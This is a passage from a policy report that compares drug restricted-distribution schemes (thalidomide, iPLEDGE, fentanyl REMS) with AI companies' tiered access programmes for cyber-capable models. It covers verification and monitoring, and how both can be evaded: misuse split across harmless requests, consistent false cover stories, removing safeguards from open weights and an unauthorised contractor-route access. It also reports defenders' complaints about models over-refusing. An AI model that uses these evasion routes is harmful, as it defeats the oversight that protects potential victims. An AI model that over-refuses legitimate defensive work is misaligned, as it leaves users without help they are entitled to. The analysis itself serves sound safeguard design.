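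This is good evidence that an organisation exists, does security work and employs people who know how to do it, but weaker evidence of what any one tester will do with the model. Anthropic addresses that risk partly by requiring the employer to attest that it carries out background checks, confines work to company accounts and devices, and controls outgoing network traffic. An attestation is a promise, so Anthropic relies on its customers' word, much as Celgene relied on what patients and doctors reported about contraception.

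The grid tests might justify Specialized Access, but running a power grid does not by itself qualify the company. It must prove it has authority to test such systems, explain what its red team can't do with Red Team Access, and have single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application to this tier in depth. Claims Journal reported that existing Glasswing members will move into the tier, so some may hold the least restricted access because they were selected earlier, without having met these criteria as new applicants.

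An applicant who qualifies only for a lower tier can use that tier while Anthropic considers the rest of the application. Refused applicants may reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence.

### Switching the access on

The power company's administrator must complete two steps before the approval unlocks anything: assign the programme to a workspace, which is a separate compartment of the company's account, and add the people who need it. The workspace can't be the default one. For the two higher tiers, the administrator may add only members of the team named in the application, and API keys must be off. Anthropic's software shows which conditions a workspace doesn't meet and keeps it inactive until it meets them.

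The same software counts users against the limit. Every administrator takes up one of the 75 or 25 places, even if they test nothing. If an organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until the number falls again, which gives it a strong reason to keep its list short.

The limits apply to people rather than to the amount of work, so one tester can use the model every day, subject only to the usage limits and charges of the customer's plan. The published rules have no equivalent of thalidomide's monthly authorisation and set no date on which an approved team must qualify again, although Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

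Customers on the cheaper plans have fewer settings. Defense Access applies automatically for individuals who have it, and on a Team plan it covers every user in the organisation. Anthropic recommends that large organisations give no special access to people outside security-related work, but a Team customer cannot restrict access in this way.

Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference in all three tiers. It also warns that approved users may still have legitimate requests refused.

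Using the model for other people requires separate permission. If the power company hires outside testers, their firm should apply separately. A security firm can get approval for a managed service, in which its staff operate Claude and clients receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. It can also apply to sell a restricted defensive product whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. Serving customers without approval is grounds for removal. This rule addresses diversion, in which an approved holder passes a controlled product to someone who was never approved.

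### Records of use

Anthropic requires everyone in the programme to accept data retention so that it can look for misuse after a request has passed the filters. The records should help it detect attacks that a user splits across many harmless-looking requests. The thalidomide registry served a similar purpose, but its patient surveys depended on honest replies, while stored prompts and answers show directly what a user did.

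Many businesses had bought zero data retention, an arrangement under which an AI company does not keep their prompts and answers. Anthropic now requires retention for most users of its Mythos-class models, but it told some organisations that they could use Fable without it. An organisation with such an exemption can use all the models in the Cyber Verification Program without retention for its own internal work.

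Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that Anthropic promises to delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases, log every time a person looks at them, and not train new models on them. For customers who object to handing over confidential code, Anthropic has designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers keep the records in their own cloud storage, where Anthropic's systems can still monitor them, The Stack reported. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

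The programme also requires human review of automated safety flags by default. Amazon Bedrock, a service through which businesses reach Claude on Amazon's computers, does not yet support this review, so Anthropic has limited the programme on Bedrock to organisations that already have an exemption from data retention. Oddly, this means the customers who can use the programme through Bedrock are those whose activity leaves the fewest records.

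### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's pilot grew into Daybreak, a cybersecurity programme that SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) dates to May 2026. In August the company split it into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis and secure code review, and Daybreak Red is for advanced vulnerability research and authorised attacks. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) linked the change to defenders' complaints about high refusal rates.

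Anthropic's tiers share one list of models, but at OpenAI the tier decides which models refuse less. The August launch showed how much this can matter. OpenAI compared the models on requests for advanced work, such as getting around a login check or combining several flaws into one attack, and counted how often they complied. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives these results:

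| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol but left the model's trained refusals in place, so it made almost no difference on these tasks. GPT-5.6-Cyber had extra training that made it more willing to comply and better at certain kinds of attack. The test measured willingness to comply with the most sensitive requests, not Blue's usefulness for everyday defence, where the filters may be the main obstacle.

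By the end of November, Blue's effect depended on the model. OpenAI told customers that it lowered refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol and two of the GPT-6 models. For GPT-6 Astra and the 6.1 models, it did so only inside an organisation that also had approval for Red. The newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, kept their standard safeguards under Blue, so defenders needed Red to get fewer refusals from the strongest models.

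OpenAI placed further restrictions on GPT-6 Cyber, which it announced on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the limits that researchers set. Even an organisation approved for Red needs separate approval to use the model, and OpenAI must verify its security setup. API requests must also come from an approved internet address.

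Individuals can normally get only Blue, and they must be at least 18. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes two checks. OpenAI uses the verification company Persona to check a government ID and the applicant's identity, and it considers other signals such as the condition of the device. Since 1 September 2026, users have also had to log in with a physical security key. The identity check connects the account to a real person, and the key makes it harder for someone who has stolen the password to use the account. The key cannot stop an approved user from misusing the account or lending someone the key.

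In August OpenAI apologised to some individual Blue users for an error in its verification process and removed their access. It invited those it had contacted to reapply under the current requirements but did not guarantee approval. At that time, applicants who failed verification could not retry or appeal, and support staff could not override or explain the result. Anthropic lets applicants try again after seven days, which is better for people whose evidence was incomplete but also gives dishonest applicants another chance.

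As at Anthropic, access must still be turned on after approval. An administrator enables Daybreak for particular people or projects, and in OpenAI's coding app the user must also turn on a switch before making a request. Users can leave it off to keep the ordinary safeguards for work that does not need reduced ones. Organisations may not resell Daybreak access or build it into products for their own customers. Firms that serve others have a separate partner programme, whose members include Accenture, IBM and KPMG, according to OpenAI.

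### Access to biological capabilities

Anthropic keeps its biology filters in place in every tier of the Cyber Verification Program, so approval for cyber work does not carry over to biology.

OpenAI announced a separate route, the Life Science Research Special Access Program, when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. The program was to give vetted organisations in fields such as biodefence a less restricted version of the model. OpenAI planned to check that each applicant had a legitimate intended use and adequate biosafety and security controls. It would approve only a limited number of uses and keep its safeguards on other subjects, including chemistry.

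Evžen Wybitul proposed a more general design in a 2025 paper, *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*. He argued that a safety system often can't judge a request without knowing who made it and why, so it will refuse some harmless people and help some dangerous ones. Under his proposal, a developer would identify dual-use answers and release them only to users verified to receive that kind of material. The paper is a conceptual outline and does not test a working system.

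The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit that also works on biosecurity, published a tiered framework for access to biological AI tools in January 2026. These tools include specialised models that help scientists design proteins or predict what a genetic sequence does. Under the framework, a developer can leave low-risk tools open and reserve strict checks for tools that could do the most harm.

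*Know Your Scientist*, a paper from February 2026, adapts know-your-customer checks to the same tools. Universities and other research institutions would vouch for their scientists. Software would compare the sequences a model produces with known dangerous ones, and the provider would watch for behaviour that did not fit a user's declared research. The paper focuses on users because a filter may miss a new sequence that has a harmful function but barely resembles any known one.

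An institution that vouches for a scientist would play a role somewhat like the prescribing doctor's. It knows the scientist and has a reputation to lose. But it also wants its researchers to have the best tools, so it is not neutral. Scientists without an institution would need another way to get access.

### The missing pharmacist

Celgene certified the pharmacists who dispensed thalidomide, so they were not wholly independent, but each was a separate professional who could refuse to dispense it. Anthropic and OpenAI have no separate professional in that role. Each company makes the model, decides who qualifies, sets the filters and monitors use, while the customer's own administrator turns on access. For Specialized Access, the US government reviews applicants but not each use.

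Cloud companies such as Amazon and Google are in roughly the right position to verify users, since many customers reach Claude through them. Currently, Anthropic rather than the cloud companies decides who enters the Cyber Verification Program, using its own portal for customers on every cloud. OpenAI has treated such intermediaries as a possible source of risk because it may know less about the user and the purpose of a request that comes through them.

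The table below matches the parts of thalidomide's restricted distribution system with those of the AI companies' access programmes. The matches are inferences, since the companies' programme rules do not mention thalidomide.

| Part | AI cyber programmes | Thalidomide programme |
|---|---|---|
| Independent person who releases each supply | None: the customer's administrator switches access on | Certified pharmacist, who needs an authorisation for every sale |
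| Test for the danger itself | None: no test can measure a user's intentions | Pregnancy test before treatment and at set intervals |
| Limit on each supply | None: access continues until the company withdraws it | 28 days, with no refills |
| Version open to everyone | General model with misuse classifiers | None: nobody could buy a safer version of the drug |
| Useful result without direct access | Scans and repairs from a model the customer cannot prompt | None: the patient must take the drug |
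| Application and agreement | Account of the applicant's security work, acceptance of terms | Registration of doctor and pharmacy, signed patient agreement |
| Check of the person | Photo ID, business records, proof of skill for the higher Anthropic tiers | Doctor's assessment and counselling in person |
| Sorting by risk | Tiers based on the user's work and employer | Stricter rules for women who could become pregnant |
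| Limit on numbers | 75 or 25 users per organisation in Anthropic's higher tiers | 500 physicians and 500 pharmacies for the first three months, no lasting equivalent |
| Protection against use by others | Security keys, managed devices, ban on resale | Sale only to enrolled patients, return of unused capsules |
| Monitoring | Retained prompts and answers, with exemptions for some organisations | Registry, patient surveys, reports of pregnancies |
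| Government's part | Joint review of applicants for Specialized Access | FDA approval of the programme's rules, without review of individual patients |

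## Whether the checks work when users do not cooperate

Most people who took thalidomide wanted to prevent fetal exposure, as the programme's managers did. Nearly all had heard of the birth defects, and only about one patient in twenty could become pregnant. The low number of exposures is therefore weak evidence of how such checks perform on people who are careless, embarrassed or dishonest. Isotretinoin is a harder test. It treats acne, so few of its patients are too ill to conceive. About half of its American prescriptions go to women, most of them of reproductive age, and many patients are teenagers who may not want to discuss sex with a dermatologist.

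### Programmes that relied on trust

The FDA approved isotretinoin, which Roche sold as Accutane, in 1982 with a printed warning against use in pregnancy. Reports of malformations arrived within about a year, and in 1988 Roche started the Pregnancy Prevention Program. The program required doctors to get a signed consent form, order a pregnancy test and have each woman choose two methods of contraception, but nobody enforced this. *What Is the Best Approach to Reducing Birth Defects Associated with Isotretinoin?* (Abroms, Maibach and colleagues, 2006) describes Roche's own evaluation, which drew on women who volunteered. Of these, 99% remembered the instruction to avoid pregnancy, yet 36% had started treatment without a pregnancy test. The pregnancy rate was 3.4 per 1,000 courses of treatment. Boston University's *Survey of Accutane Use in Women* found a rate of 2.5 per 1,000 courses among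 447,679 women who completed follow-up.

The next programme, SMART, began around the start of 2002 and added a yellow sticker, which the doctor put on the prescription to confirm the counselling and the pregnancy tests. The pharmacist could not fill a prescription without one. According to FDA (2023), well over 90% of prescriptions carried the sticker, but about 9% of the women who received one said they had not had a pregnancy test. Abroms and colleagues report that 34% of women at risk of pregnancy missed at least one of the two required tests, and that 54% of those who were not abstinent did not use two methods of contraception. The pregnancy rate hardly changed. Roche sent stickers to any doctor who signed a letter accepting the rules, and nobody checked the stickers against laboratory results, so a sticker did not prove that the patient had been tested.

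### How iPLEDGE ties each supply to a test

iPLEDGE became compulsory on 1 March 2006. It covers every brand of isotretinoin through one database, and a pharmacy can't dispense the drug without an authorisation from it. By 2023 it had more than 20,000 active prescribers, more than 50,000 pharmacies and over 300,000 new patients a year, which made it the largest REMS the FDA had approved.

The doctor first places each patient in one of two risk categories, those who can become pregnant and those who cannot. Under the rules in force in 2023, a patient who could become pregnant went through these steps:

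1. She took a screening pregnancy test, enrolled, and then used two forms of contraception or abstained from sex for 30 days.
2. She took a second test at a certified laboratory at least 19 days after the first. If her periods were regular, it had to fall within the first five days of one.
3. The doctor entered the result and her contraceptive methods in the database. She logged in separately, entered her methods and answered questions about the risks.
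4. If her main method matched the doctor's entry and nothing else was missing, the pharmacist could get an authorisation. She had to collect the drug within seven days of giving the test sample, and could receive no more than 30 days' supply.
5. The test, the two sets of answers and the authorisation were repeated every month.

The FDA relaxed several of these rules in 2026, including the one on laboratory tests during treatment.

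Comparing the doctor's and patient's contraception entries catches misunderstandings but not lies, because a woman who falsely tells her doctor that she takes the pill will enter the same answer herself. The monthly comprehension test has a similar weakness. IPMG's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) FDA Advisory Committee Briefing Document* (2023), a submission from the drug's manufacturers, reports that more than 96% of the women who became pregnant in the ten months to December 2021 had passed the test at the first attempt. The rate was about the same among women who did not become pregnant. Most of the women who became pregnant knew the rule, so more teaching would probably not have helped them. The laboratory test was the only step that a patient could not pass by typing the right answer.

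### What the outcome studies found

*The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure* (Shin, Cheetham and colleagues, 2011) is the best comparison of iPLEDGE with the sticker programme. It covers all 8,344 women who could become pregnant and who filled an isotretinoin prescription at Kaiser Permanente's Californian health plans between March 2004 and February 2008, two years on either side of the switch to iPLEDGE. Together they had 9,912 courses of treatment. The researchers used medical charts to confirm fetal exposures instead of waiting for reports, and found 29.

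Under iPLEDGE, the rate fell from 3.11 to 2.67 exposures per 1,000 courses, a difference that chance could easily explain. The estimated relative risk was 0.76, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.36 to 1.61, so the data fit anything from a fall of nearly two-thirds to a rise of about 60%. With so few exposures, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. It also compared iPLEDGE with an earlier safety programme, so it can't show how many pregnancies there would have been with no programme.

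The manufacturers are more confident. They report fewer than one pregnancy a year per 1,000 women who received at least one authorisation, compared with 45 unintended pregnancies per 1,000 American women aged 15 to 44. They concede that the two figures are not directly comparable. A course of isotretinoin usually lasts 15 to 20 weeks, whereas the national figure covers a year. The manufacturers' figure also depends on someone reporting each pregnancy to the registry. It is well below what Shin and colleagues found in medical charts. Missed reports could explain part of the gap, although the two cover different years.

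The manufacturers also draw a comparison with Canada, where a voluntary programme asks for written consent, two pregnancy tests before treatment and two contraceptives, but has no system for monitoring compliance. They quote a Canadian rate of 16 to 24 pregnancies per 1,000 women during treatment. *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability*, which summarises the same research, gives 186 to 367 pregnancies during treatment among 59,271 women, or 3.1 to 6.2 per 1,000. The manufacturers' figures may be annual rates.

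These women took 102,308 courses, so the Canadian rate was 1.8 to 3.6 pregnancies per 1,000 courses. The rate Shin and colleagues found under iPLEDGE falls within that range. The two studies identified pregnancies differently and covered different populations, so the overlap doesn't prove that the Canadian programme works as well. But it removes most of the apparent advantage that the manufacturers claim for iPLEDGE.

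### Why the reported counts are hard to read

Counts of reported pregnancies are also hard to interpret. The FDA reported 122 exposed pregnancies in iPLEDGE's first year, compared with 120 in an earlier year, according to *Administrative Burden of iPLEDGE Deters Isotretinoin Prescriptions*.

A difference that small means little, and even a large rise would not prove that iPLEDGE had failed. A new programme that asks doctors, pharmacists and patients to report pregnancies can collect more reports even if the number of pregnancies stays the same. A count of reports also doesn't account for how many women took the drug, so a fall in prescribing can look like an improvement in safety. *Signal mining and analysis of adverse events associated with Isotretinoin*, which covers 20 years of American and European reports, ranks unexpected pregnancy among the drug's 30 strongest signals. That ranking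 may partly reflect diligent reporting, because the drug's programme asks about pregnancy every month.

The iPLEDGE registry recorded 184 pregnancies in the ten months to December 2021, or about 220 a year. Its records of who took the drug also have gaps. *iPLEDGE Weaknesses* (Cyrulnik, Gewirtzman and colleagues, 2016) compared the database with the medical charts of 357 patients treated between 2006 and 2010 and found that they agreed in only 73.1% of cases. In most of the mismatches, the chart listed a prescription that did not appear in iPLEDGE. Some of those patients may never have collected the drug, which would make the database right. In the rest, iPLEDGE showed a supply that the chart did not mention, which is harder to explain innocently. The study covered the investigators' own patients, so other practices may keep better or worse records.

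### Why pregnancies continued

A pregnancy test before treatment can keep the drug from women who are already pregnant, but it cannot prevent later pregnancies. Under SMART, an estimated 13% of exposed pregnancies began before treatment, 32% began in the month after it ended, and the rest, more than half, began while the woman was taking the drug. Even perfect testing before the first dose would therefore have prevented only about one in eight of these exposures.

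iPLEDGE also has its clearest success here. Over 16 years, it found at least 516 pregnancies in women who had tested negative at screening but positive on the second test, before they received any isotretinoin. Without the second test, some of them would have noticed the pregnancy and not started treatment, but probably not all.

The monthly tests during isotretinoin treatment offer less protection, because a positive result usually means that the exposure has already happened. Among the 124 pregnancies in the 2021 figures with a known length of exposure, the median was 16.5 days. The drug's label warns that any amount can cause severe defects, even over a short period. Thalidomide's weekly tests in the first month could catch a pregnancy before the sensitive period began.

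The rest of the programme depends on contraception, which it cannot observe. The most common reasons for pregnancy under SMART were failed attempts at abstinence, ineffective or inconsistent contraception, unexpected sex and contraceptives that did not work. In a separate study of 14 pregnancies under the 1988 programme, eight women used no contraception and five used only one method.

Collins, Moreau and colleagues, in *Compliance with pregnancy prevention measures during isotretinoin therapy*, surveyed women anonymously about what they did under iPLEDGE. The anonymity matters because a woman who admits a lapse to her doctor may lose her prescription. Healio's *Women treated with isotretinoin did not strictly adhere to contraception use* (2013) reports that 21 of the 75 women said abstinence was their main way of avoiding pregnancy, and that four of those 21 had been sexually active during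 treatment. With so small a sample, the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 42%. The survey also can't separate women who lied when they enrolled from those who meant to abstain and changed their minds. The risk to a fetus is the same in both cases, but a stricter identity check or a sterner warning would do little to prevent a change of mind.

Some patients cheat on the required pregnancy tests. During the COVID-19 pandemic, iPLEDGE accepted home tests, and the FDA's 2023 review cites published reports of patients falsifying the results. Reported pregnancies stayed stable from 2020 to 2022, but the agency did not know how many patients had used home tests, or whether those who became pregnant had used them more often. FDA's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)* now tells doctors who accept home tests during treatment to have procedures that limit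 falsification. Tests before treatment, which do the most to prevent exposure, must still take place in a medical setting.

In the same 2006 article as Abroms, the dermatologist Steven Feldman argued the sceptical side, doubting that a uniform programme could do better than a careful doctor. He also wondered whether regular testing made some patients careless because they thought early detection would protect the baby. No direct evidence supports that second worry. In 2011 the chair of an FDA advisory committee suggested that iPLEDGE might have "maximized our ability to control people" and that some failures would remain unless the FDA banned the drug.

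### Fentanyl and the unchecked promise

iPLEDGE at least had a laboratory result. The REMS for fast-acting fentanyl products relied on statements from the people it was meant to control. These lozenges, tablets and sprays release a powerful opioid through the lining of the mouth or nose. The FDA approved them only for sudden bursts of pain in cancer patients who are already opioid-tolerant, meaning that they have taken a substantial dose of another opioid every day for at least a week. In anyone else, a dose can stop breathing.

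From March 2012, prescribers, pharmacists and patients had to enrol in a US programme for fast-acting fentanyl and certify that they understood the risks. In *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* (2019), Rollman, Heyward and colleagues examined 4,877 pages of FDA documents about the programme, obtained through a freedom of information request. In manufacturers' surveys, most participants knew that patients without opioid tolerance should not get these drugs, including 88% of the prescribers who replied after five years. But only a small minority of the doctors contacted had replied, and they may have been the more conscientious ones.

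However, when the manufacturers analysed insurance claims after four years, they found that 12,916 of 25,322 patients (51%) were not opioid-tolerant when they received the drug. A year later, the figure was between 34.6% and 55.4%, depending on the product. The FDA first asked for such an analysis in August 2015, more than three years after the programme began. It concluded in December 2017 that the programme was not meeting its overall goal.

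The form originally had the doctor state, "My patient is opioid tolerant". Early in the programme, after manufacturers and some doctors complained that this restricted clinical judgment, the FDA replaced it with a statement that the doctor understood what opioid tolerance meant. This weakened the programme's central promise, because a doctor could now sign truthfully and still prescribe to a patient who was not opioid tolerant.

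The programme may still have done some good. *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program* (Fleischman, Auth and colleagues, 2019) analysed all 99,601 prescriptions for these products recorded from 2010 to 2014 by Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older and disabled Americans. Before the programme, 30% of first prescriptions went to patients without known tolerance. That share fell by about a fifth when the programme started and kept falling afterwards. Total prescribing dropped by 27% at first but returned to near its old level by the end of 2014, although fewer doctors were prescribing. The rebound coincided with rising sales of one new spray, whose maker reportedly helped doctors and patients through the enrolment steps.

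The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Fleischman and colleagues counted a patient as tolerant if the average opioid dose was high enough over any of several periods of up to 90 days. The manufacturers used a stricter test, requiring a sufficient supply immediately before the fentanyl prescription. Claims data can also miss opioids that patients paid for in cash. Both sets of figures are compatible with improvement from a bad starting point. *Assessment of Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing of Opioid Analgesics Requiring Prior Opioid Tolerance* covered a wider group of drugs, including extended-release opioids, and found no evidence of prior tolerance in more than half of the patients who received them.

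The failure is striking because pharmacists could have checked for opioid tolerance by looking for earlier opioid prescriptions in a patient's pharmacy records before dispensing fentanyl. The programme asked people whether they knew the rule but did not check whether they had followed it. Psychiatric News' *Study Finds REMS Program for Fentanyl Formulation Inadequate* reports that the FDA later sought more documentation and a patient registry.

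### Identity and purpose

AI companies face a more difficult kind of user, one who intends harm. Someone who wants an AI model's help to attack a hospital network will prepare for the check. A woman who lies about abstinence does not want a damaged pregnancy, and most doctors who gave fentanyl to the wrong patients presumably did not want to harm them.

Proof of identity solves only part of the problem. A photo ID and a live selfie can show that an account belongs to a particular person, which lets the company exclude people on official sanctions lists and makes it harder for a user it has removed to return under another name. Knowing that the company can trace misuse to them may also deter some people. But identity documents don't show intentions, so a person with no record who plans a first attack will pass. Evidence of skill, such as a certificate in attack techniques, doesn't show intentions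 either. It supports an honest tester's application, but it also shows that a dishonest applicant could do serious damage.

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes checks that come closer to verifying a user's purpose. A research institution would vouch for each scientist, and the company hosting a biological AI tool would compare the scientist's declared use with what they actually do. If a vaccine researcher working on influenza generated sequences that resemble viral proteins, a reviewer could confirm that this fits the project. If a user who claimed to study mitochondrial genomes generated the same sequences, the mismatch would lead to a closer review.

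Checking whether a user's statements and actions are consistent would catch people with a poor cover story. But it has the same weakness as iPLEDGE's two contraception entries, because a careful liar can keep the two consistent. A well-prepared attacker would claim to be developing an influenza vaccine. The institution's part is more useful, because the scientist's coworkers may know whether the vaccine project exists. But an institution cannot see what its scientist does with the model, as Feldman and colleagues acknowledge, and an insider with a real project can misuse the same access.

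Part of a user's purpose can sometimes be checked, as opioid tolerance could be. One example is whether a security tester has authority over a system. An AI company could ask the tester to place a code on the target system before the model helps to attack it. This proof would be recent, specific and hard to fake, and would be the closest thing in AI to a pregnancy test. Its major weakness is that the tester could learn a technique on a system he controls and then use it on one he doesn't. It is also hard to think of a similar test for biology, where the same experiment may serve a vaccine or a weapon.

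### What the supplier can see after supply

The supplier of a hosted model, which runs on computers the AI company or its cloud partner controls, can monitor its use more closely than a pharmacist can monitor a patient's use of thalidomide. Every request passes through the supplier's systems, so the supplier can record it, block the answer, and suspend the account before the next request. Once a patient leaves with her capsules, the pharmacist has no way of knowing whether she takes them, shares them or stops using contraception, and the next chance to intervene comes when she returns for more, about a month later. Feldman and colleagues rely on the supplier's ability to see requests, but they compare their scheme with banking, so the comparison with pharmacies is this report's inference.

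Continuous monitoring makes lying at enrolment less useful, because the user has to keep behaving like the person described in the application. Researchers studying isotretinoin had to ask women anonymously whether they had followed the rules, whereas an AI company with complete records could check.

This advantage has limits. Suspending an account does not recall an answer the user has already copied, so monitoring works better against attacks that need many steps than against those that need only one answer. It also works only where the supplier keeps records, and some approved organisations are exempt from data retention. The supplier must also recognise a dangerous request, which is especially difficult in biology because no current method reliably predicts whether an unfamiliar sequence is harmful.

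False alarms are another problem, as they were for thalidomide's pregnancy tests. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 out of 10,000 approved users intend harm, and that a monitoring system flags 90% of them and 1% of the others. It would flag nine dangerous users and about 100 harmless ones. Any system for detecting rare misuse will have this difficulty. Feldman and colleagues would therefore require a person to review each case before the company suspends anyone, and would let the company hold back a suspicious output in the meantime. That seems a sensible compromise, though it slows down honest researchers whose ordinary work resembles misuse.

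Someone must also act on what the records show. The fentanyl manufacturers had a plan for suspending prescribers who broke the rules, but over five years they reported removing none for inappropriate prescribing. An AI company can review its records within minutes rather than years if it assigns people to do so, but to act on them it must be willing to lose the customer.

None of this shows how often approved users of Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes have misused them. *Know Your Scientist* describes a design, so it has no record of misuse. Useful evidence would include the number of accounts each company reviewed, the number it suspended and why, and the results of sending test applicants with false stories. A company's statement that it had found no misuse would mean little without those figures. The fentanyl manufacturers' four-year report listed no cases of prescribing to patients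 without opioid tolerance, although the same report contained the claims analysis that found 12,916 of them.

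## Harm that bypasses the access check

An access check can correctly decide who may receive a product and still fail to prevent harm. An approved holder may share the product, and someone without approval may get the same thing elsewhere. With AI, a model can also do damage while its developer is testing it, when there is no customer to check.

### Thalidomide births in Brazil

Brazil took thalidomide off the market in 1962 and approved it again in 1965 for ENL, the inflammatory complication of leprosy. Brazil has far more leprosy patients than the United States. Its doctors diagnosed 26,875 new cases in 2017, and *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil* estimates that about 9,000 of these patients would develop ENL.

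Thalidomide continued to cause birth defects in Brazil. The same review cites a study that identified 33 affected Brazilian children born between 1969 and the mid-1990s, 20 of them in the 1980s. Two patients' organisations reported 65 cases in 1993, probably including some of the same children. In the ten cases that reached a Latin American birth-defects register, every mother had leprosy and had taken thalidomide while pregnant, so most had probably taken their own medicine rather than someone else's.

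Two of the three cases recorded in 2005 and 2006 involved shared pills. In the state of Rondônia, a woman who didn't know she was pregnant took thalidomide prescribed to her husband for ENL. In Rio Grande do Sul, a 17-year-old took her mother's myeloma pills and had twins, one of whom died. The third woman, in Maranhão, had been taking thalidomide for her own ENL since 2003.

Before a birth in Maranhão in 2010, the mother took several thalidomide tablets that were in the house, not yet knowing she was pregnant. Her treatment had stopped because she was not using contraception, so the contraception rule had been applied correctly, but too late to keep her from taking the drug.

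These are only the cases that somebody recognised and reported. To look for others, *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil* (Vianna, Lopez-Camelo and colleagues, 2011) counted babies whose limb defects matched the pattern thalidomide causes. In the participating hospitals, the rate rose from 1.92 per 10,000 births in 1982–1999 to 3.10 in 2000–2008, when Brazil was allowing the drug for more diseases.

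Thalidomide may not explain that increase, because several genetic syndromes cause similar defects and specialist hospitals had begun to receive more pregnancies in which a scan had already found a problem. When the researchers left out those hospitals, the rate went from 1.59 to 2.18. The margins of error overlapped, so they no longer counted it as an increase. They also examined 96 babies born with limb defects between March 2007 and February 2008. Two, both from one hospital in the northeast, looked like thalidomide cases, but their mothers denied taking the drug. The mothers may have been right, or they may have forgotten, feared blame or taken a pill without knowing what it was.

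A later study of all Brazilian births from 2005 to 2010 found that more children had such defects where the government distributed more thalidomide. This makes a causal link more likely, although it can't show that any particular mother took the drug.

### How Brazil's controls differed

Since 2011 Brazil's written rules have looked much like the American ones. Doctors must register, patients must sign a form, and women who could become pregnant must show that they use contraception and have taken pregnancy tests. A pharmacist may dispense no more than 30 days' treatment. One public laboratory makes all the tablets, and the health ministry buys them.

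The United States and Brazil differ mainly in how they control dispensing. An American pharmacist needs an authorisation from a central system for every sale. Brazil's rules required the ministry to build a national register of thalidomide patients, but it still had none when the review appeared in 2020, and local records could be on paper. Inspectors found health centres dispensing the drug without valid accreditation between 2014 and 2016. In a 2015 survey of primary care centres, only 43% had a responsible pharmacist. Vianna and colleagues report that until 2010 there was no information about the exact destination of about four million tablets a year.

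Some of the Brazilian harm therefore came from weak access checks rather than from people bypassing strong ones. In the two shared-pill cases, however, checking the patient more carefully wouldn't have protected the wife or the daughter. A complete register would have listed a man with ENL and a woman with myeloma, each collecting a supply, and both might have qualified under American rules too.

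Other American rules, such as small supplies and the return of unused capsules, limit sharing, but they aren't the only reason for the very low American count of exposed pregnancies, because few patients there could become pregnant. About 70% of the tablets Brazil's health ministry bought between 1998 and 2018 went to its leprosy programme, so there may have been more women of childbearing age among the patients and in their homes. The five exposures in pregnancy reported from 2015 to 2018 came after the stricter rules took effect, but they were still under investigation in 2020, so it isn't clear whether sharing caused any of them.

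### Isotretinoin from sellers outside iPLEDGE

Patients can get isotretinoin from sellers outside iPLEDGE, the American programme that restricts it. iPLEDGE stops American pharmacies from dispensing the drug without an authorisation, but it does not cover pharmacies abroad. *Isotretinoin; A review on the Utilization Pattern in Pregnancy* describes a survey of 116 pharmacists in Saudi Arabia, 20% of whom dispensed isotretinoin without a prescription.

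Large online platforms sell isotretinoin too, in addition to these over-the-counter sales. *Use of failure mode and effect analysis to reduce patient safety risks* used the drug as its example in mapping how five popular Chinese platforms sell prescription medicines. According to the study, China's risk information on isotretinoin draws on other countries' rules and lacks more detailed controls.

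Neither source measures how many people buy isotretinoin online without a prescription, or how many pregnancies follow. iPLEDGE's figures don't show this either, because an American who ordered the drug from abroad would be missing from its database, and so would her pregnancy unless someone reported it. A programme that drove patients to foreign websites could appear to get safer, because its recorded pregnancies would fall.

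### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and planned to give it only to selected organisations. Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) says that a handful of people in a private online forum got access the same day. Bloomberg based its story on documents and a person familiar with the matter. Fortune (2026) reported that one member of the group worked for an outside contractor of Anthropic.

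The group used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity, and still had access when Bloomberg published on 21 April. The unauthorised use therefore lasted at least two weeks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web reported that the company had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or anything else outside that vendor's environment.

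The leak came through a contractor whose staff needed some access to do their jobs, not from Anthropic's choice of partners. The contractor resembles the husband in Rondônia, who was a legitimate patient with pills in the house. This comparison is an inference, and it is imperfect because Anthropic can cut off access to a hosted model. But Anthropic has to notice the problem first, and its statement suggests that it learned of this leak from a journalist.

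No known harm followed, but only because these users apparently didn't want to attack anyone. Attackers with the same access would have had two weeks to use a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its skill at attacks.

### How far open-weight models trail in cybersecurity

People who cannot get a drug from one maker can sometimes get it from another, as the buyers' clubs did when they imported thalidomide from Brazil. But a rival maker needs a factory, and each tablet can be used only once. A competitor's AI model can have the same capabilities as a restricted one, and if the competitor publishes the weights, anyone can copy them for almost nothing and remove the safeguards.

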